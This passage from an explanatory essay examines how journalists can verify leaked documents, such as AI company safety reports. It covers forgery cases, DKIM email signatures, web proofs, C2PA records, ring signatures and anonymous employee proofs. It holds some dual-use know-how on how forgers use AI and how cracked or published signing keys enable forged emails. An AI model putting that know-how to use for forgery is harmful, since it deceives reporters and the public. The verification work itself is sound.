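The comparison was possible only because Satter cooperated. Other victims may be unwilling or forbidden to publish the originals. Navalny was in a worse position because the forger had added his name to documents that belonged to other people. If someone altered an AI company's leaked test results, the company could also have to choose whether to publish the genuine report, which might contain secrets it did not want to release.

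A tainted leak also makes ordinary spot checks misleading. Suppose a release of 10,000 documents includes ten scandalous ones, five of them forged. A reporter who picks 20 documents at random and confirms them all can correctly conclude that the release is mostly genuine. But each scandalous document still has a 50% chance of being forged, and those are the ones the reporter wants to publish.

### The Macron campaign and the unnamed fakes

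Two days before the final round of the French presidential election in May 2017, hackers released a large set of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign. The campaign almost immediately said that some were fake. France's electoral authority advised the media not to pass the material on, citing the fakes and possible legal consequences. Citizen Lab suggests the resulting uncertainty made journalists less eager to report what they found.

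The response was much faster than the investigation of Satter's documents, but it established much less, since Macron's campaign did not say which files were fake. Greenberg points out that Hillary Clinton's campaign had given a similar warning about its emails in 2016, also without saying which were fake. Like a company's general denial, such a warning is weak evidence against any particular file, though it was a good reason to delay publication.

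After the vote, Macron's staff said that the campaign had probably planted some of the fakes to waste the hackers' time. If so, it also weakened the best method of checking the leak, which was to compare the leaked files with the campaign's archive. A match normally shows that a file is authentic, but not if the archive contains deliberate fakes. The campaign would then need a reliable private list of the fakes, and outsiders would have to trust that list.

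### Storm-1516 and the staged whistleblower

Some forgers invent the source as well as the evidence. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation that began in about 2023. Microsoft's researchers divide its method into three stages, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. First, a fake whistleblower or journalist appears in a video on a channel created for the purpose. A network of secretly managed websites then spreads the story, and finally pro-Russian officials and others repeat it. Someone who first sees the story at the last stage may think several outlets have confirmed it, when they all rely on one video.

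VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, analysed 77 of these operations up to March 2025. They generally used deepfakes and videos of varying quality, sometimes with amateur actors. Their main aim seemed to be discrediting Ukraine's government, but they also targeted European leaders, especially around elections. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* describes fabricated corruption scandals aimed at Moldova's governing party before the country's 2025 elections.

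AI has made such videos much cheaper to produce. Microsoft counted more than 1,000 AI-generated videos made for Storm-1516 in the first three months of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. This count isn't directly comparable to VIGINUM's 77 operations, since one operation may use many videos. EDMO, a European network of disinformation researchers, reports that the stories have reached millions of views and that Western politicians have repeated some of them, either unwittingly or because it suited them.

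In October 2024 a video spread online in which a man accused Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for US vice-president, of abusing him years earlier. Researchers linked the video to Storm-1516. The man used the name of a real former student at the school where Walz had taught. Within about a week the Washington Post had found the former student, who said he was not the person in the video. His denial exposed the impersonation without anyone having to decide whether the face and voice were artificial. Exposing the video would have been much harder if the man in it had stayed anonymous.

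Investigators can also study how a story spreads. *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, traces the online infrastructure behind one campaign. DFRLab notes that several sources attribute Storm-1516 to Russian state actors. The US Treasury has sanctioned a Russian organisation, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, over deepfakes about candidates in the 2024 American election, and VIGINUM thinks the center may also make Storm-1516's content. This kind of evidence works well for exposing a campaign but less well for exposing a single video, because although a new channel with no history is suspicious, a frightened employee of an AI company might well open one too.

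### What a forger with AI can avoid

Physical tests are the easiest for forgers to avoid, and AI is only part of the reason. A PDF has no paper to test. CBS had only copies, so its experts had no original ink to examine. CyberBerkut posted Satter's report as screenshots, which removed the metadata, the hidden details of when and how someone made a file. Laboratory work is still useful when investigators can get a printed original or the phone that supposedly made a recording.

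AI also helps forgers avoid many errors of fact, language and format. A current model with web access can look up who was a minister in a given year, imitate a letterhead from a sample and notice a dollar amount in a column of dates. It would probably have caught most of the known mistakes in the Niger letters. The volume of material that impressed people in 1957 and 1983 is now very weak evidence of authenticity, and Schneier's remark that thousands of documents are difficult to forge is out of date. One reader objected at the time, pointing out that computers were already writing routine articles.

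An AI model cannot look up a fact that nobody has published. Better software would not have shown the food-delivery hoaxer of 2026 what a real Uber badge looked like. Each private detail in a forgery is another chance for error. If a forger made independent guesses about ten internal details, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 11% of the time. A long forgery is therefore risky to show to an insider, even though it is easy to make. The risk is much smaller for someone who starts with stolen files, as the forger of Satter's report did, because nearly all the details are already correct.

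A chain of custody is still hard to fake. AI can write a plausible story about how a report left a company, and messages to support it, but it can't supply a real colleague whom the reporter can find independently and who remembers handing the report over. Still, a gap in the chain counts for less against an insider at an AI company than it did against CBS's memos, because the insider may have honest reasons for refusing to name colleagues. A story that changes when someone checks it, as Burkett's did, counts against a source much more than a refusal does.

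Comparing a leaked document with the original still works as well as it did in 2017, because a better generator can't change a copy that someone else already holds. The copy has to come from somewhere the forger could not reach, and Stern failed to ensure this. The method is also much better at exposing altered documents than invented ones. If a forger makes up an entire safety report, there is no original to compare it with, and the company's denial would again be weak evidence.

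### Why people believed the forgeries

Many of these forgeries were easy to expose once the right people examined them, so delays often had more to do with people's decisions than with the methods available. Competition was one cause. The Sunday Times, which had bought the British rights to the Hitler Diaries, went ahead with its story even after Trevor-Roper told the paper he was having second thoughts. CBS broadcast the Killian story within a week of getting the first memos, partly because its staff feared that a rival would air it first. A forger can create this pressure just by mentioning that other reporters are interested, as the food-delivery hoaxer did.

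Secrecy did similar damage. Stern was so afraid of losing its exclusive that it kept the Hitler Diaries from most of the people who could have exposed them. Reporters with a leak from an AI company have a better reason for secrecy, since showing the file around could identify the source. But they can still show part of it. One page of the diaries was enough to test the paper, and also the handwriting, provided that the comparison samples came from a public archive.

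The forgeries also fitted what their audiences already suspected. Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme before 1991, and reporters had been asking about Bush's military service for years. The changes to Satter's report matched a story of foreign interference that many Russians already knew. If a claim fits the known facts, it is reasonable to think it more likely even before seeing the document. But it is a mistake to count the same fit again as a sign that the document is authentic. Forgers choose stories that people are ready to believe, so a good fit is about as likely in a forgery as in a real leak. A memo in which an AI company hides a dangerous test result would fit many people's expectations, which is a reason to check it as carefully as a memo that surprised them.

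## Can cryptography show that a leaked file is genuine?

The changes to David Satter's report came to light because he still had the original and agreed to share it. A digital signature can expose tampering without the owner's help. If a company's server signed a file when someone sent it, anyone with the matching public key can check years later whether the file has been altered. Most company files have no signature, and email is the main exception, largely by accident.

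### How a stranger checks an old email

Mail servers sign outgoing messages using a system called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, to stop spammers from impersonating other senders. According to Microsoft's setup guide, the sender's server signs the body of the message and the important header fields, including the sender, recipient, subject and date. It puts the signature, the name of the signing domain and a label for the key in the header, most of which mail programs hide. The receiving server uses the domain and label to look up the public key in the domain name system, the internet's public directory. If the signature matches, nobody has changed the signed parts since the sender's server signed them.

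The receiving server needs this assurance only during delivery, which can take hours or days, but the signature stays in the mailbox. Companies periodically replace their keys and remove the old public keys from the directory, so some people archive them. In October 2020 the security expert Robert Graham verified an email that an adviser to the Ukrainian energy company Burisma had apparently sent from a Gmail address to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, in April 2015. Google no longer used the signing key, but copies of the matching public key survived elsewhere, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains on the blog Cryptography Engineering.

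The check requires the raw message with its full header. A printout or screenshot lacks the signature, and an ordinary forward is a new message without the old header. The New York Post had published the 2015 email as a PDF, which nobody could check. *Yes, we can validate leaked emails* (2020), a post on Graham's blog Errata Security, pointed out that anyone who could export the PDF could have exported the raw message just as easily. Graham verified the email about two weeks later, after the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, supplied a complete copy.

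A source who uses Gmail can share a raw message by choosing "Show Original", downloading the file and sending it as an attachment. A free program then fetches the public key and tests the signature, as ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* explains. ProPublica had used this method on emails from Marc Kasowitz, one of President Trump's lawyers. His law firm did not sign its mail, but Google's server had added a similar signature, known as ARC, on arrival, which confirmed that ProPublica had exactly what its source had received.

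A failed check is much less informative than a successful one, because a reporter can't tell from the failure alone whether anyone tampered with the message. Errata Security (2016) shows that verification fails when someone adds a political slogan to the top of a signed email. But ProPublica warns that a stray space added by a mail server also makes it fail, and a replaced key can too.

### How much of a real leak has a valid signature?

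In October 2016 WikiLeaks was publishing emails that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. A conservative outlet ran the DKIM test on nearly 23,000 of them, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*. The headline overstates the result, because only about a quarter of the emails passed, while another quarter failed and half had no signature to test.

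The failures are poor evidence of forgery. About half of the failed messages dated from 2007 to 2014, but the test relied on the keys that servers were publishing in 2016. An archive of old public keys might have allowed some of them to be verified. Many of the failed messages were advertisements, including some from the shoe shop Foot Locker, and a forger would have had little reason to alter those.

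People had disputed some of the messages that passed. Donna Brazile, the acting head of the Democratic Party, claimed that an email about a debate question she had received in advance was "doctored", but its signature was valid. Tim Kaine, Clinton's running mate, suggested that a 2015 email might be doctored because it wrongly said Clinton had already chosen him. *Are the Clinton WikiLeaks emails doctored, or are they authentic?* (Carroll, 2016) reports that its signature was valid too. But the email only repeated what another man was telling two senators over dinner, so it could be exactly what its author sent and still be wrong about Kaine. Matt Tait, a security consultant Carroll interviewed, added that signatures cannot show whether the hackers held some emails back.

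The Hunter Biden drive was harder to examine. It supposedly held a copy of the data on a laptop that Biden had left at a repair shop, and it reached The Washington Post through a political researcher. According to the Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022), Green and another expert, Jake Williams, could verify only nearly 22,000 of its nearly 129,000 emails, about 17%. They found no clear sign of tampering, but people had handled the drive so carelessly that much of the evidence of any tampering would have been lost.

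That damage did not affect the signed emails, because each one can be checked separately, whatever happened to the rest of the disk. But the most famous email on the drive had no verifiable signature. It seemed to suggest that "the big guy", widely taken to mean Joe Biden, would get a share of a business deal. This comes from the newspaper's main story, which emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022), a post on a blog hostile to the laptop's promoters, quotes at length.

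The Washington Post therefore also looked for outside support. Swedish government records confirmed emails about an office Biden had rented, and bank documents from Senate investigators matched others. Other recipients confirmed some of the emails to the newspaper.

A forger can leave the signature off, so how much a missing signature suggests forgery depends on how often genuine messages lack one. Suppose 99% of genuine raw messages from one provider have a valid signature and a forger cannot make one. A forged message is then 100 times as likely as a genuine one to lack a valid signature. If the provider signed only half its mail, a forged message would be twice as likely to lack one. Neither figure applies to a printout, which never has a signature.

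### Who could have made the signature?

A DKIM signature identifies a domain, such as a company's, not the person who typed the message. Jon Callas, who helped design the system, says in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (2016) that this was deliberate, because the designers feared that a tool against spam could become a tool for surveillance. On some systems one user can send mail under another user's name and still get a valid signature. A hacker who copies a company's mail from its server may also find the signing key there, and could then sign forged messages with any date.

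How much this matters depends on the mail service. In the same discussion, John Levine replied that Gmail doesn't let one user send mail as another. The hackers had tricked Podesta into revealing a password, and there was no evidence that they had broken into Google. Six years later, Green and Williams thought the signed Burisma emails were probably authentic. They cautioned that someone who had hacked Burisma could have faked its signatures, but that faked Google signatures were much less likely.

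Callas objected that companies do not guard DKIM keys closely and that the most damaging passages in a leak are the most likely to be forged. The second point is a good reason to look for other evidence before publishing a scandalous email. But a forger would need a stolen Google key to add even one false sentence to a signed Gmail message, and the second point doesn't make such a theft likely.

In an AI company, the people who could forge a signed email from an executive would mainly be mail administrators, anyone who could log in to the executive's account, and a hacker with the signing key. Most employees could not, and neither could an outsider with only a chatbot, like the food-delivery hoaxer. But a valid signature does not show that what the email says is true. Ford (2020), in *Fact Check*, quotes Graham's own caution that the 2015 email thanking Hunter Biden for an introduction to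 his father might have referred to a secret meeting or to a handshake at a party.

### Mail that never leaves the company

The emails an AI insider most wants to prove genuine are often between colleagues, and many of these have no DKIM signature. Microsoft says its service omits the signature when the sender and recipient are in the same domain, or in two domains that one organisation controls. In *No DKIM for internal mails?* (Stainczyk, 2023), a customer who had noticed this asked how to turn signing on. A volunteer expert answered that the system already treats internal mail as trusted and only signs messages sent out to the internet.

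It is less clear whether Google's email service signs messages sent within a company. Google's *Enhance security for outgoing email (DKIM)* says that it signs "all email messages", but the guide is about outgoing mail and does not mention internal messages. The only way to be sure is to check the header of a genuine internal message.

If the warnings that two OpenAI employees sent to executives stayed within a system like Microsoft's, they have no cryptographic signature. Even if The New York Times had viewed them on an employee's screen, it would then have had no mathematical proof of who wrote them.

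If an employee forwarded an executive's internal email to a personal account, the company's server would sign the forwarded message, but the employee could have edited the quoted text first. The signature would show that the employee's account sent those words on about that date. This may be useful evidence that the story was not invented later, but it doesn't show that the executive wrote the quoted text.

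Email between AI companies and outsiders is more promising. The companies write to outside testers, cloud suppliers, investors and regulators, and both sides may sign their messages. Suppose an outside laboratory emails a company a report that the company's model failed a safety test. The laboratory's signature stays with the message in the recipient's mailbox. An insider who finds it there could show, without the laboratory's cooperation, that the laboratory's server sent the report.

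### Should companies publish their old signing keys?

In a 2020 post on Cryptography Engineering, Green argues that email companies should make old signatures worthless as proof. At the time, a thief who broke into a Gmail account could get years of private messages along with proof that they were authentic. Green argues that this proof makes stolen mail more valuable to blackmailers, and that customers never asked for it. Green proposes that companies replace their signing keys every few weeks and then publish the old secret keys. Anyone could then forge an old email with a valid signature, so the owner of a stolen one could plausibly deny it.

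The history supports Green's claim that DKIM signatures were never meant to provide lasting proof. In *DKIM Key Sizes*, a discussion among the standard's maintainers, one participant recalled that they wanted signatures to work for about a week. They had apparently not discussed whether anyone should be able to verify them for longer.

Replacing keys without publishing the old secret keys would achieve much less. A news organisation could regularly save a provider's public keys and go on checking old mail, as diziet (2023) notes in the blog post *DKIM*. The post introduces a free tool that replaces keys, publishes the old secret ones, and adds a notice to each email so that anyone who later tests the signature knows the secret key is public.

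*KeyForge* (Specter, Park and Green, 2021) proposes a more ambitious design for "non-attributable email", in which the receiving server can still reject spam but a thief cannot later convince an informed outsider that a stolen message is authentic. Its signatures are "forward-forgeable". Each is convincing for a short time, after which the sender's server releases information that lets anybody make signatures for that period. The researchers' working version used 42% less bandwidth per message than DKIM with a standard 2048-bit key. A related design, TimeForge, has the same aim.

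Many readers of Green's post objected. One thought knowing whether a politician had sent an email was more valuable than making stolen mail deniable, since hackers would steal it anyway. Another saw no evidence that DKIM had led to more thefts, and warned that published keys would make forgeries look more convincing to people who did not understand them. A reader who claimed to be one of DKIM's authors called lasting proof "a nice accident" and said companies found it useful in cases of employee misconduct.

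Most email users are not public figures, and their private messages deserve protection. Green notes that people who want provable emails can sign them on purpose. But an executive who is hiding a dangerous test result is unlikely to do that, so under an opt-in system, most of the emails that matter to a regulator could not be proved genuine. An AI company could adopt Green's proposal for good security reasons and still deprive its own whistleblowers of one of the few checks that outsiders can do themselves.

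### How an early timestamp preserves a signature

An insider can keep a signature useful by timestamping the email before the secret key becomes public. Suppose a server signs a message on 3 March and the company publishes the key on 1 June. From then on, the signature alone doesn't prove that the server signed the message, because anyone could have used the published key to forge it. But if the recipient got a trusted service to timestamp the hash of the raw message on 10 March, the signed message must have existed while the key was still secret.

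Green accepts that this works but considers it largely irrelevant, because the usual danger is a thief who obtains years of old mail at once. An insider, however, may have received the message themselves and can timestamp it the same week. The insider has to keep the raw file unaltered. Someone independent, such as a reporter or a public archive, should also save the company's public key, because a copy supplied only by the insider could be fake.

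The insider doesn't have to decide at that point whether to leak anything, since the timestamping service receives only a hash. A single timestamp can also cover a whole folder. A program hashes each file, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and continues until one hash is left. For a folder of 1,000 files, about ten of these hashes are enough to prove that any one file was included, so the insider can reveal that file and keep the other 999 secret.

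### What the 2026 RSA findings mean for old emails

Most DKIM signatures use a method called RSA. An RSA public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who can find those primes can work out the secret key. Longer keys make this harder. In 2012 a security researcher, Zachary Harris, showed that 512-bit keys like Google's at the time could be cracked within hours on rented computers, and he forged emails from Google's founders. Google and others moved to 1024 or 2048 bits, according to Green. Keys short enough to crack had been common before that, according to rya.nc's *dkim privates*, so signatures from those years deserve little trust.

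Keys of 1024 bits are now close to being breakable too. In September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to adapt existing software and factored RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. The previous record had lasted 16 days, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eisele (2026) reports in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the computing that 30 graphics chips do in a year. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and factor the keys that need less computing than earlier methods. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*.

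The new forgery method is probably the smaller danger for old emails. Forging one signature takes four billion queries, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*. Those queries presumably have to go to a machine that still signs with the key, and mail servers no longer sign with retired keys.

Factoring is more worrying because it needs only the public key, which anyone can get from an archive. By the usual formula for the running time of the best known method, a 1024-bit number should take roughly 30 times as much work to factor as an 896-bit one. That would be about 900 GPU-years, without counting DeepMind's improvement, or about $16 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A hoaxer would not pay that, but a government might, and it could then forge any number of emails dated to the years when the company used the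 key.

The company doesn't need to factor anything, because it has always had its own secret key and could have signed a backdated email at any time. If it produces an old signed email in its own defence, the signature doesn't prove when the email was written.

Anyone checking a leaked email should therefore find out how long the key was and when the signed message first became public. WikiLeaks published Podesta's emails ten years before these findings, so the findings hardly weaken the signatures. A message from 2019 that was signed with a 1024-bit key and first appeared in 2027 would be much less convincing, unless a service using a stronger method than the email's had timestamped it earlier. In 2025, Microsoft's guide still gave 1024 bits as the default key length for companies that used its command-line tool to set up DKIM for their own domain.

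On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that these discoveries did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

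### Web proofs and the need for a witness

Much of an AI company's information is on internal web pages. Suppose an employee opens a dashboard showing that a model gave usable help with a cyberattack in 40% of trials. It is easy to forge a screenshot of the dashboard, or even a complete recording of the data its server sent.

TLS, which protects connections between browsers and web servers, proves to the employee's browser that the data came from the right server. But the browser and server authenticate the data with a shared key, so the employee could use that key to forge a reply that looks exactly like a real one. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* concludes that a session someone recorded alone is no more convincing than a screenshot. Nobody can fix this problem later, because the server never signed the page.

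A web proof, also known as zkTLS, adds a witness to the connection while it is happening. TLSNotary, an open-source project, does this in three steps:

1. The employee requests the page, and the employee's computer and the witness's computer jointly carry out the cryptographic work that the browser would normally do alone. Neither has the whole key, so the employee can't invent a reply, and the witness can't read the real one.
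2. The employee chooses which parts of the page to reveal. A zero-knowledge proof can also establish a fact about a hidden part, for instance that a failure rate was above 30%, without revealing the exact rate.
3. The witness confirms that the revealed parts match the recorded session and checks the server's certificate, which shows whose website it was.

A reporter who acts as the witness has very strong evidence that the company's server sent that figure. Readers don't, because the reporter and the employee could have fabricated the session together. The reporter can sign a statement about the session, and anyone can check the signature, but the statement is only as credible as the reporter. This still helps, because readers then have to trust a newspaper with a reputation to lose instead of an anonymous employee.

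If the reporter isn't available, an independent organisation can be the witness. TLSNotary suggests getting separate statements from several organisations and accepting the result only if enough of them agree, so the employee would have to corrupt more than one. The project has no way to remove the need for trust altogether.

The software was not ready for high-stakes use in mid-2026. In May its developers, a research group at the Ethereum Foundation, rated their roadmap 75% complete and planned a production-ready version for the second half of the year, according to PSE's *TLSNotary*. They had paused work on supporting TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, so the software could not yet work with websites that accept only that version. In June the project still offered an alpha version and invited people to try to break it.

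Web proofs also face practical obstacles inside a company. PSE was also reviewing a simpler mode in which the witness's computer relays the connection, but an outside witness can't normally reach a page on a private network. The joint method avoids this problem because the employee's computer makes the connection. Some internal sites use certificates that only the company's own machines recognise, which would make it harder to prove who owns the server. An insider who has already lost access can't produce a web proof.

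Web proofs could partly make up for the lack of signatures on internal email. An employee could open the company's webmail and prove that it displayed a message from an executive. However, many mail services let users add messages to their own mailboxes, including messages with a made-up sender. A company chat service would often be a better source, because an ordinary member usually can't post a message from a colleague's account. Even a perfect proof shows only what the server sent. If employees can edit a dashboard, one of them could enter a false figure and then prove that the dashboard displayed it.

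### C2PA and signed photographs

Under C2PA, the standard for signed media records, the camera or program that makes a file lists facts about it, such as the time, the device and any edits, together with a hash of the content. It signs the list with a secret key and adds a certificate that links the key to a known manufacturer or software company. An editing program can then add its own signed record that refers to the earlier one. If every program that handles a picture supports the standard, a viewer can trace the edited version back to the camera.

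The standard has spread fastest in photography. In 2023, Leica released the first camera with it built in. Sony and Nikon have since added it to some models, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign photos taken with their default camera app. OpenAI and Adobe attach records to images made with their AI tools. The standard also covers PDFs, but few companies sign the ordinary memos and test reports an insider might leak.

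Social networks and messaging apps often delete the record when they compress a file, and a screenshot never copies it. A missing record is therefore about as uninformative as a missing watermark.

A valid record can also be misleading. In September 2025 the photographer Adam Horshack found that Nikon's Z6III could combine a new exposure with an older image on its memory card, even one from a camera without C2PA, and sign the result as a picture it had taken. Nikon suspended its authentication service and revoked the certificates it had issued, and the revocation also cast doubt on honest photographers' pictures.

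Forgers can fool even a signing camera that has no such flaw by photographing a fake. If someone uses a signing phone to photograph a forged dashboard on a laptop, the record will correctly show that the phone took the picture. This is a serious weakness for leaks because insiders often provide photographs of screens. A signed photo of a damaged building is much better evidence, since a forger can't easily build a fake one.

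The record can endanger the source too. It may include the time, the location and the model of the phone or camera. If a camera uses the same certificate for every picture, an investigator could match a leaked photo to one the source had posted under their own name. Google avoids this on the Pixel 10 by using a new key and certificate for each picture. Editing programs may also save a small preview of the earlier version, so a name the source blurred out could still be readable.

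Deleting the record removes these clues but also destroys the proof. A source could give the full file to one trusted reporter, who would check the signature and publish a copy without the record. Readers would have to rely on the reporter's word, much as they would with a web proof.

### What outsiders could check in an AI company's records

Many companies manage their code with Git, which links each saved change, or commit, to the one before. A commit's ID is a hash that covers the files, the author's name, the date and the previous commit's ID, so altering an old commit changes every later ID. If a company publishes code along with its full history, outsiders can check whether a leaked commit belongs to that history. But most internal code never becomes public, and Git accepts whatever name and date a user types, so a forger can invent an entire history that is consistent. Some companies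 require programmers to sign commits, which makes this kind of forgery much harder.

Evaluation logs and meeting recordings usually have no cryptographic signature. A log is often a text file that anyone can edit, and most phones and meeting apps do not sign audio. An insider can timestamp either, but an outsider will need evidence from outside the file to know who made it.

| Record | Usually signed? | What an outsider could check | What would remain uncertain |
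|---|---|---|---|
| Email to or from another organisation | Often, with DKIM | The sending domain and whether the text has changed, if the raw message is available | Who typed it, and whether someone had stolen or cracked the key |
| Email within the company | Not on Microsoft's service; unclear on Google's | A timestamp, or a web proof from webmail | Whether the named sender wrote it |
| Chat messages | No | A web proof, if the insider still has access | Whether someone else used the account, and what the rest of the conversation said |
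| Evaluation logs | Rarely | A timestamp showing that the log existed before a certain event | Who made it, whether the figures are real and whether later tests replaced them |
| Code commits | Sometimes | The programmer's signature, or a match with published code history | The real author and date of an unsigned commit |
| Dashboards | No | A web proof of the page as the server sent it | Whether someone entered false data, and how far to trust the witness |
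| Meeting audio | Rarely | A timestamp, or a C2PA record if the recording app adds one | Whose voices they are, and whether someone played a fake into the microphone |

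## Can sources prove that they are insiders without giving their names?

In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Many signers wanted to stay anonymous, but the letter would have meant little if outsiders could sign it. The organisers therefore checked privately that each signer worked at one of the two companies. Signers could confirm a work email address or upload other evidence, such as a photograph of a staff badge.

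The letter had more than 160 signatures from Google employees and more than 40 from OpenAI employees on the first day, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The total soon passed 450, with about half of the signatures anonymous, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. It later reached almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

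According to the letter's website, an outsider found a bug in the verification system and signed under a joke name, which the organisers noticed within ten minutes. There may have been other false signatures, since a badge photograph is now easy to forge and only the organisers saw the evidence.

Anonymous signers had to trust the organisers to keep their names secret and safe from hackers. The organisers said they had no ties to any AI company. Anyone who confirmed a work address by email may also have left a record on their employer's mail server. Readers could not check an anonymous signature themselves, so they had to trust the organisers too.

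Some employees still signed anonymously in July 2026, when staff at several AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI development if necessary. In a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of the 1,134 signatures (24%) were anonymous. The share had been about half in February, and it probably fell because signing was less risky. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic's chief executive signed the July statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

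### How a ring signature works

Cryptography can remove the need for anyone to hold a list of names. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) describes a cabinet minister who wants to tell a journalist about the prime minister's escapades. An ordinary digital signature would reveal which minister sent the message, while an unsigned message could have come from anyone. The paper's solution is a ring signature, which proves that someone in a chosen group signed the message without revealing who.

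Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe work at an AI company and each has a public key and a matching secret key. Each public key turns one number into another. Anyone can do this calculation forwards, but only the owner of the secret key can start from a chosen output and find the input that produces it. Ana wants to sign as "one of the three". With small invented numbers, it would work like this:

1. Ana hashes the message, which gives a target of 50.
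2. Ana picks a random input for each colleague. Ben's public key turns 12 into 37, and Chloe's turns 81 into 95.
3. The last two digits of the sum of all three outputs must match the target. Since 37 and 95 make 132, Ana needs an output of 18 to bring the sum to 150.
4. Ana uses the secret key to find an input that produces 18, which is 64.
5. Ana publishes the message, the three public keys and the inputs 64, 12 and 81.

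A reporter puts the three inputs through the public keys, gets 18, 37 and 95, and sees that the sum ends in 50. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody could realistically hit the target by luck, so someone must have used a secret key. But the reporter can't tell whose, because Ben could have picked 64 and 81 at random and used his own secret key to find 12. The signature also doesn't work for any other message, because a different message has a different target.

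Simple addition would be too weak in practice. Rivest and colleagues point out that with nine members and certain RSA keys, a forger could reach the right total without any secret key. Their design therefore scrambles the running result after each member:

E(y₃ ⊕ E(y₂ ⊕ E(y₁ ⊕ v))) = v

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the three outputs, v is a random starting value, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. E is a scrambling function whose key is the hash of the message. The calculation has to end at v, which closes the ring.

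Every set of inputs that satisfies this equation is equally likely, whoever signed, so even unlimited computing power can't reveal the signer from the signature alone. Someone who cracked Ana's key years later would still not know whether she had signed, which is reassuring now that 1024-bit RSA keys are close to breakable. Forgery is a bigger worry, because an outsider who cracked any one member's key could sign as a member of the ring. Adding a colleague with a weak key therefore makes the signature less convincing.

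Ana doesn't need permission from Ben or Chloe, who may never learn that they are in the ring. An older method, the group signature, needs a manager who sets up the group and can later identify the signer, and sources could hardly trust an employer with that role.

If a reporter publishes a ring signature, readers can check it themselves. They don't have to trust a witness, as they would with a web proof. But they do need to know that the public keys belong to the named employees. If Ana supplied all the keys, she could be an outsider who made three new ones and put employees' names on them.

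A ring can also consist of just the source and the reporter. The reporter knows that the source signed, because the reporter didn't, but can't prove it to anyone else because the reporter could have made the same signature. This would suit a source who is willing to be known to one reporter but fears that someone might later seize the reporter's files.

### Crypto-Book and the missing keys

Most employees have no public key that a colleague could include in a ring signature. *Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) creates keys for people's existing Facebook and PayPal accounts, so a source can look up a colleague's public key even if that colleague has never heard of the system.

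Several independent servers each create one part of every secret key. The source logs in to Facebook, which confirms to each server that the source owns the account. The servers send their parts to the source, whose computer adds them together to form the key. As long as one server is honest, the others can't reconstruct the key.

Collecting a key could arouse suspicion if the source were the only person at the company to do so. A source can therefore anonymously ask the servers to invite a list of people, including the source, to collect their keys. This protects the source only if some of the others accept. Otherwise, anyone who can see the servers' records would suspect the one person who collected a key.

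Maheswaran and colleagues combined this with SecureDrop, a system that newsrooms use to receive files from anonymous sources. The source picks a group of colleagues, signs the document as a member of that group and uploads it. The journalist sees the list of possible signers and can check that one of them signed the document. With 100 people in the group, signing took 0.56 seconds and checking 0.38 seconds.

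Crypto-Book uses linkable ring signatures, which let anyone see whether the same unknown person made two signatures. An open letter would need this feature, because otherwise one employee could sign it 100 times. Linkability also lets a reporter recognise a source who returns with a second document. But linkable signatures offer less protection than the original design, because anyone who obtains a member's secret key can test whether it made an old signature. Crypto-Book's servers can replace their master secrets every few months so that nobody can recreate old keys from them, but a source would still have to delete their own copy of the old key.

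The biggest weakness for verifying AI insiders is that a Facebook account does not prove where someone works, so the reporter must separately confirm that the accounts in the ring belong to employees. Facebook could also impersonate a user, although requiring a PayPal account in the same name would make that harder.

### Proofs from a company login

StealthNote, a message board for anonymous employees, relies on the Google workplace accounts that some companies already give their staff. When someone chooses "Sign in with Google", Google sends back a token, a short piece of digitally signed text that includes the user's email address. Showing the whole token would prove that the source has an account at the company, but it would also reveal the source's email address and perhaps name.

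StealthNote hides those details with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The process has four steps:

1. The source's browser creates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the public key in a field of the login request called the nonce, which an app can fill with any value.
2. The source signs in with a work account. Google copies the nonce into the token and signs the whole token.
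3. The browser makes a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a token with Google's valid signature, an address at the company's domain and this temporary public key. The token itself stays on the source's device.
4. The source signs a message with the temporary secret key and posts it with the proof.

According to a technical note by mempirate (2025), which links to the code, readers check the proof against Google's public key, then check that the temporary key signed the message and has not expired. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025) describes a simpler version in which the token contains a hash of the message. Both versions tie the message to the login, so nobody can attach the proof to a different message.

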